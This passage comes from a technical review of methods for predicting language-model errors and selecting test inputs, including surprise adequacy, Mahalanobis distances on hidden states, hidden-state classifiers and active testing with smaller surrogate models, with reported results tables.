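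Averaging over a prompt causes a different distortion. A value of 2,557 at the first token adds 51 to that neuron's average in a 50-token prompt but only 13 in a 200-token prompt, so the distance largely reflects prompt length. A tester who knows about the problem can easily fix it by leaving out the affected tokens or by first rescaling every neuron to a variance of 1. Rescaling also helps with outlier features, a separate group of neurons with large values at many tokens, of which Sun and colleagues found ten in LLaMA2-7B.

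### What counts as a wrong answer

Testing whether a ranking works requires deciding which answers are wrong. Free-form answers have no single correct label, and the four tasks in Agnimo and colleagues' study each use a different rule. In one, a response fails if human annotators mark any part of it as unsupported by the supplied documents, even if that part is true. In another, a second language model compares short answers with a reference answer. In a third, the questions are about things that don't exist, and a response fails unless it rejects the premise.

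The fourth task asks for long answers, which the second model splits into separate claims and checks against Wikipedia. The quality score combines $P$, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with $R$, the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32:

$$F_1@32=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A response counts as an error if it scores below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has $P=1$ and $R=0.31$, which gives 0.48. An answer with 40 claims, half of them unsupported, has $P=0.5$ and $R=0.63$, which gives 0.56. The short, accurate answer therefore counts as an error, while the half-unsupported one passes. The rule makes sense for someone who wants full answers, but a tester looking for false statements would reverse both labels.

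Li and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing tasks with explicit rules, but those rules are narrow. In the computer security task, the model has to give the catalogue identifier for a described weakness or attack technique. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that isn't in the catalogue, but a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct.

A tester can pick one definition of an error and measure against it, but a score that finds errors well under that definition may do badly under another. Better access or statistics would not remove this disagreement between definitions. It affects every method of predicting errors, including the model's own confidence.

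### Familiar mistakes and strange but easy questions

All of this work would be wasted if unfamiliar inputs weren't the ones the model gets wrong. People often ask whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the wrong answer, yes, is also common. A model that had learned this myth would answer yes with a familiar trace and a low surprise score. A current model probably answers correctly, because the correction is also widespread, but a less famous myth would cause the same problem.

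An invented text might read, "The blorvik left Sessel at 4.15 and reached Dunmarrow at 5.30." If asked when the blorvik left Sessel, the model only has to copy the time. But most of the nouns are new, so the trace may well be far from the reference set. A tester who labels the most surprising questions first would check this answer and skip the one about the Great Wall.

Language models differ from image classifiers here because of their training data. A classifier learns from labels that people meant to be correct, so if a new image resembles the training images, that is some reason to trust the prediction. A language model learns in pre-training to predict text, including its mistakes, so when most writers repeat a myth, the myth is the correct prediction. Familiarity alone therefore can't distinguish a common truth from a common falsehood, even if the tester has every hidden state and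 all the pre-training data. This is the most serious objection in principle to using surprise on language models.

Questions about an obscure village or an animal species that doesn't exist are unfamiliar, and a model that answers them without knowing the facts is likely to be wrong. Surprise could work well on a test set of such questions and fail on a test set of popular myths, so a result from either would be weak evidence about the other.

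A score can also appear to detect errors when it only tracks how difficult the questions are. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses hidden states from early in an answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. On one set of questions, it clearly beat simple features of the text. On a second set, designed to test for difficulty, features of the question predicted errors about as well as the classifier. The hidden states still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

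A tester could apply the same check to surprise by having the model answer each question several times and comparing the surprise scores of its right and wrong answers. A score based on a trace of the prompt alone would fail, because it would be the same for every answer to a question. Such a score could still help choose which questions to label, since hard questions are worth labelling. But the tester may not need hidden states to find hard questions if the model's record on earlier ones shows which topics it tends to get wrong.

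## Language models: what the evidence shows

No published study seems to apply LSA, DSA or MDSA to the free text that a current language model writes. In the closest study, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella apply all three to language models for code, but only to versions that output a label. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who use other names, such as density-based uncertainty, for measuring how far hidden states lie from a reference set. Some test whether this distance identifies unfamiliar texts and others whether it identifies wrong answers, and a score can do well at one and badly at the other.

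### Unfamiliar articles and poor summaries

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested such distances on a summarisation model and an English-French translation model. The summarisation model was trained on BBC news articles paired with short summaries. Its encoder reads the article and its decoder writes the summary. The researchers averaged the encoder's last-layer hidden states over the article to get an input trace, and did the same with the decoder's states over the summary to get an output trace.

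They then computed the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD):

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x)=\big(a(x)-\mu_T\big)^{\top}S_T^{-1}\big(a(x)-\mu_T\big)-\big(a(x)-\mu_B\big)^{\top}S_B^{-1}\big(a(x)-\mu_B\big)$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $S_T$ are the mean and covariance of traces from the model's own task (10,000 BBC examples). $\mu_B$ and $S_B$ are the same statistics for a background set of 10,000 pages from a general web crawl. For output traces, the task set contains human-written summaries, and the background set contains the model's summaries of the web pages.

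Each half of the formula is MDSA squared, and squaring can change which text ranks higher by the difference between the two distances. Suppose text A is 10 from the task set and 8 from the background, and text B is 4 from the task set and 1 from the background. B ranks first on plain distances, with a difference of 3 to A's 2, but A ranks first on squared distances, with a difference of 36 to B's 15. Ren and colleagues use squares because half the squared distance is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density, up to a constant. RMD therefore compares how likely the trace is under the Gaussian for each set.

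The table shows how well each score separated other texts from BBC articles, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random one of the other texts scores higher than a random BBC article. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the words of its own summary. The classifier is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the task's output traces from the background's.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chats |
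|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Squared MDSA, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Squared MDSA, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Distances detected unfamiliar texts far better than perplexity did, and subtracting the background helped most when these were similar to the familiar ones, such as news from another publisher. Perplexity scored below 0.5 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means the model tended to be more confident about them than about BBC articles, even though some of its summaries of them were useless. For a story about a man who fled from the police into a creek, it wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

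To test whether the scores also identify poor summaries, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. The next table gives the Kendall rank correlation between scores and ratings. Like Spearman's, it ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that worse summaries tended to get higher scores. With only 100 summaries per source, chance alone can easily produce values between about −0.13 and 0.13.

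| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chats | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

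The classifier was the best of these scores at recognising CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it has the lowest correlation with the ratings across all four sources. Input RMD hardly correlates with the ratings within any one source, but its overall correlation is 0.336 because the sources differ in quality. On a scale up to 1, the average rating was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for chats. Input RMD detects where a text comes from, which a tester usually knows.

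Output RMD was better than perplexity at identifying poor summaries of Reddit stories and chats. But on BBC articles, the kind of text the model was trained on, it was almost unrelated to the summaries' ratings, while perplexity had a correlation of 0.256. A tester whose test set resembles the training data would do better with perplexity.

The translation results favour perplexity more strongly. Across all the translation datasets, its correlation with an automatic measure of quality was 0.286, compared with 0.195 for input RMD. A dataset of legal texts shows how detecting unfamiliar text and finding bad translations can conflict. Input RMD did not identify these texts as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.389, but the model translated them better than any other dataset, so a low score was correct for the purpose of finding bad translations.

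The last row of the ratings table combines perplexity and RMD without using labels. Ren and colleagues convert each score to a percentile and add the two, so a summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for RMD gets 110. A linear regression they fitted to automatic quality scores for a tenth of the data did only slightly better, at 0.422. Agnimo and colleagues combine perplexity and Mahalanobis distance in a similar way to the percentile sum.

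*Rainproof* (2022) finds several clusters in the encoder features of translation models and argues that the Mahalanobis distance is therefore poorly suited to text generation. The same concern led Kim and Yoo to their multimodal formulas. But in Ren and colleagues' tests, the distance to the 1,000th nearest training trace, which requires no assumption about clusters, did worse than RMD. Using output traces, it separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.958 for RMD.

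### Scoring each token

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested distances on two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They used eleven datasets of questions, maths problems and texts to summarise. When they averaged the hidden states over the answer and then computed a distance, as Ren and colleagues had done, the ranking was in most cases no better than random. It was better than random on a set of school maths problems, but even there ranking by the probability of the answer worked better.

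Vazhentsev and colleagues' alternative is to score every token and then average the scores:

$$U_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{l,i}-\mu_l\big)^{\top}S_l^{-1}\big(h_{l,i}-\mu_l\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $h_{l,i}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $S_l$ are the mean and covariance of the reference tokens at that layer. The order of scoring and averaging matters because deviations in opposite directions cancel if they are averaged first. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its values for two tokens are 6 and −6. The average trace is 0, so the score is 0. Scoring each token first gives 36 for both, so the average score is 36.

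Scoring tokens first gave better rankings on every dataset except one for chat summarisation, where the methods did about equally well. The middle layers usually worked best. Averaging can still hide a short mistake, as it can hide a small patch of unusual pixels in a road image.

This method uses labelled answers twice. The reference set contains tokens only from answers that an automatic check accepted because they either matched the reference answer exactly or agreed with it well enough. Vazhentsev and colleagues then trained a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at all layers.

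The table compares this method with others on Llama 3.1 by their prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly average quality improves as one discards the most suspicious answers. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes EigenScore and SAPLMA, which also use hidden states. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary among several answers to the same question. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is true. The token distances here are relative, with a background set as in RMD.

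| Dataset | Answer probability | EigenScore | SAPLMA | Token distances | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needs labelled answers?* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.450 | 0.402 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
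| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.356 | 0.043 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| GSM8k, school maths | 0.380 | 0.430 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 0.405 | 0.196 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

On four of the seven datasets, the answer's probability ranked answers better than token distances did, although it needs no labels, reference set or training. Distances did better on medical questions, maths and multiple-choice exams. Adding the probability to the regression gave the best result on five of the seven datasets, so hidden states contain information about mistakes that the probability misses.

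Vazhentsev and colleagues also built a reference set without correctness labels, using all of the model's answers, right and wrong, much as MDSA uses training data. This version consistently did worse than the one built only from accepted answers. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, keeping only the accepted answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. The effect on TruthfulQA is what one would expect if familiar falsehoods are a problem, because an unfiltered reference set includes the misconceptions that the model repeats.

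### What the labels cost

On most of the datasets, training the score on 200 to 500 labelled answers gave results only slightly worse than training it on 2,000 to 5,000. Labelling 300 answers is reasonable for a tester who wants to rank 10,000, but a tester who can label only 400 would use most of them for training. Those labels can also be used to estimate the model's accuracy. If the model is right 70% of the time, 300 randomly chosen answers give an estimate with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

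A tester with a new task could also reuse labels from earlier ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on all datasets but one and tested it on the remaining one. Combining distances with probability inside the regression then often failed. On TruthfulQA, the ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of probability alone, and SAPLMA's fell to 0.009. A different way of combining the finished distance score with probability worked better, and it is the most encouraging result for a tester who has only old labels. It reached 0.283 on TruthfulQA, 0.644 on SciQ and 0.770 on MMLU, compared with 0.277, 0.582 and 0.405 for probability alone.

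Distances are also quick to compute. The two combined methods added 5 to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that compare several answers added 315 to 700%.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested methods for finding individual false claims in long answers from Mistral 7B, another open-weight model. Distances alone reached an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a method based on the model's probabilities. Combining the two gave 0.750, a small improvement over probabilities alone for a method that requires labelled answers. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

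### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Many recent methods train a classifier directly on hidden states instead of computing a distance. One such method is MIND. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) joins the last token's hidden state to the average hidden state over the answer. A small neural network then learns from labelled answers to tell correct ones from hallucinations, which are statements the model made up.

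Mathematically, distances and classifiers can be very similar. Ren and colleagues show that if both sets in RMD have the same covariance $S$, the quadratic terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x)=2\,(\mu_B-\mu_T)^{\top}S^{-1}a(x)+\text{constant}$$

This score is a weighted sum of the neuron values, which is also what logistic regression computes before converting it to a probability. With one neuron of value $a$, a task mean of 0, a background mean of 4 and a variance of 1, the score is $8a-16$. The important choice is which two sets of data to compare. Comparing task data with web pages requires no labels, but the score then measures how unfamiliar an input is, rather than whether the model will get it wrong. Measuring errors requires comparing right and wrong answers, which someone has to label first.

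*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the hidden states of a second model, the observer, which reads the tested model's response. The observers range from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Testers could use this method on closed models, whose text they can read but whose hidden states they can't access, so it avoids one of the main obstacles to using surprise. However, the score describes how the observer represents the response, so it can't reveal anything that appears only inside the tested model.

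The early-warning classifier in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of answers to maths problems, excluding answers that had stated a result by then. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple text features and 0.641 for a word-based classifier. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the advantage of 0.118 over the word-based classifier is uncertain (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206).

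Such results depend on how researchers build the test. Li and colleagues kept all answers to the same prompt together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a classifier could learn which prompts the model tends to get wrong and appear to detect errors in new answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a different problem in MedHallu, a set of medical answers. GPT-4 wrote the answer pairs in this set with the reference answer visible in the prompt. A direction computed from the hidden states of such pairs reflects how closely the wording agrees with the reference, so it does not help with answers that a model writes on its own.

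### Comparing an answer with related text

A tester can avoid labels by comparing a model's answers to the same question. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) plots which neurons each answer activates for selected questions. The answers tend to form clusters, and the wrong ones tend to lie at the edges. The tester can therefore judge how surprising each answer is relative to the others, without training data. This can fail when a model is consistently wrong. If nine of ten answers repeat the same myth, for example, the correct one is the outlier.

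EigenScore similarly uses the variation between answers, and the results above show that this can be unreliable. It ranked trivia answers well but was close to random on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD. It performed better than the answer's probability only on school maths.

When a model answers from documents supplied with the question, those documents can serve as a reference. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures the distance between the hidden states of the query and those of the response. It uses the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens, because the signal is less clear in whole-layer states. The usual version needs a small labelled set. The paper reports that the method also transfers well from a related task, judging whether one text follows from another, so it can work without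 labelled hallucinations. A response can still be false if it stays close to documents that are wrong.

### Surprise on models for code

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella tested the original formulas on 17 models fine-tuned from 12 open models, such as CodeBERT and CodeLLaMA-7B. The tasks were to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code contains a security weakness, and which kinds of maintenance problem it has. For each task, the researchers compared seven features of the inputs and thirteen ways of selecting what to check, including simple random sampling.

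In tests on language models, scores based on the model's uncertainty were effective at finding failures early, while surprise and other scores based on its internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. The first finding matches the result for image classifiers, where DeepGini beat surprise at finding mistakes. The second supports using surprise to decide which inputs to sample for a weighted estimate of accuracy.

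Performance varied greatly between tasks and models, which is unsurprising given how much the models differ in accuracy. One classifies 99% of its code pairs correctly, so a random sample of 100 contains about one failure. Another is right on only 42% of its inputs, so a sample of that size contains about 58 failures. Test selection is therefore more useful for the first model, because random sampling already finds failures quickly in the second.

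*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* leaves generated code to future work. The features it tests apply to a single label and have no direct equivalent for a sequence of tokens. A different definition of failure would also make the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

Research on neuron coverage, an older approach that counts which neurons a test set activates, suggests that in language models too, an input's novelty is a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They compared inputs designed to cause mistakes with inputs that contained only noise. The inputs designed to cause mistakes raised coverage by 0.32% more than the noisy ones. Most of the extra coverage therefore came from the inputs being new, whether or not the model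 got them wrong. Coverage was better at measuring how varied a test set is. It behaved as intended in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another.

### Estimating accuracy with a smaller model

A tester who mainly wants to know how good a language model is can use active testing, the weighted sampling method that Kossen and colleagues introduced. Their original method repeatedly trains a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct labels. This training takes a lot of compute at the size of a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues greatly reduce the compute by using an existing model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never updating it.

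The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. Berrada and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose test inputs for the 70-billion version. They draw each input with a probability proportional to the model's expected loss according to the surrogate, which is

$$-\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi$ gives the surrogate's probabilities for each label $y$ and $p$ gives those of the tested model. Suppose the surrogate gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. If the tested model gives it 0.9 too, the expected loss is 0.33. If the tested model gives it 0.1, the expected loss is 2.08, so the second input is about six times as likely to be drawn. Disagreement with a second model thus does the job that Kim and colleagues gave to distance from the training data.

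On four text classification datasets with up to 400 labels, this reduced the error of the estimate by a median of 32% across all conditions, compared with random sampling. Typical reductions were 25 to 50%, and the largest was about 80%. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, which for random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction means that 400 actively chosen labels give about as accurate an estimate as 590 random ones. These figures are for average log loss, which also depends on the model's confidence, so the reduction in labels needed may differ for plain accuracy.

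The tester can save computation as well as labels by choosing inputs using the surrogate's own uncertainty and running the large model only on those. With a pool of 10,000 and 400 labels, this cuts the number of runs by 96%. It worked surprisingly well in the one setting that Berrada and colleagues tested. Estimating the loss from labels that the surrogate generates worked much less well in most cases. As with Hyundai's skipped images, any mistakes in those labels directly affect the estimate.

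Active testing failed on one combination of model and dataset because of wrong labels. In that case, the 70-billion-parameter model classified film reviews, with another copy of itself as the surrogate. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss were mislabelled. The problem disappeared when they removed 136 high-loss reviews, 67% of which were mislabelled. A good model appears to make its worst mistakes where the label is wrong. Any method that looks for failures, including surprise-based selection, will therefore tend to collect labelling errors, so someone should check the most extreme cases twice.

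On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test, active testing still beat random sampling in most cases. Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, was a good surrogate for the Llama models, possibly because a model from another family makes different mistakes.

A team normally runs active testing only once, so it also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of that result by resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels, although the paper's introduction gives 88%. With fewer labels, the estimated error was much less accurate.

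All the experiments used tasks with a fixed set of possible labels. The formula above sums over those labels, so it can't be applied directly to free-form answers, which have no short list of possibilities. The Llama 2 models also date from 2023, and a surrogate that gets most questions wrong gives little guidance about a much stronger model.

### Small benchmark subsets

People have already written answers for all the questions in public benchmarks, so running a model can take more resources than checking its answers. Berrada and colleagues cite HELM, a large collection of tests that took almost 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors to run on 30 models, or more than 600 hours per model. Choosing a subset of a benchmark saves computing time but no labeling work.

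When the answers are available, Berrada and colleagues can choose the questions on which the surrogate has the highest loss and correct for the uneven selection. The resulting estimates of the tested model's loss were more accurate than those from a random subset on three of four datasets and about as accurate on the fourth. Each subset is tailored to one model. The subsets in other work, including *tinyBenchmarks* and *Anchor Points*, are meant for comparing many models.

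Comparing models is easier than measuring each one, because they can answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 70% of a benchmark right and another gets 75%. If each answered its own random 100 questions, the difference would have a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. If they answer the same 100 questions, and exactly one model is right on 15% of them, the standard error falls to 3.8 points. A tester still couldn't reliably tell the two models apart with 100 questions, and would need about 400 to reduce the standard error to 1.9 points. Random subsets may be enough when the models are further apart. A study by Maynez and colleagues, which Berrada and colleagues discuss, found that random sampling could shrink several datasets substantially while keeping the ranking of models stable.

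### Ranking prompts by their text

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a model may pass a short test on a prompt and fail on it later. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, five attempts will all succeed 59% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for such prompts in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. It ranks the prompts that had no failures in five attempts by how likely they are to fail in further attempts, using each prompt's text and embedding (a vector that represents its meaning).

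Repeating the test on the top 10% of these prompts uncovered 25.4% of a Qwen model's hidden failures and 18.7% of a Gemma model's. A random 10% would have uncovered 10%. The method ranks prompts by their content and their relationships to other prompts, so it can work on closed models if the tester has some earlier results to learn from.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) also works from the input text and selects varied tests by the distances between them. Its diversity-based methods generally found more failures than the alternatives. The best distance measure was based on how well texts compress together for some tasks, and on embeddings for others. The paper suggests predicting the best measure from the task's characteristics, but no one yet knows how to do this reliably.
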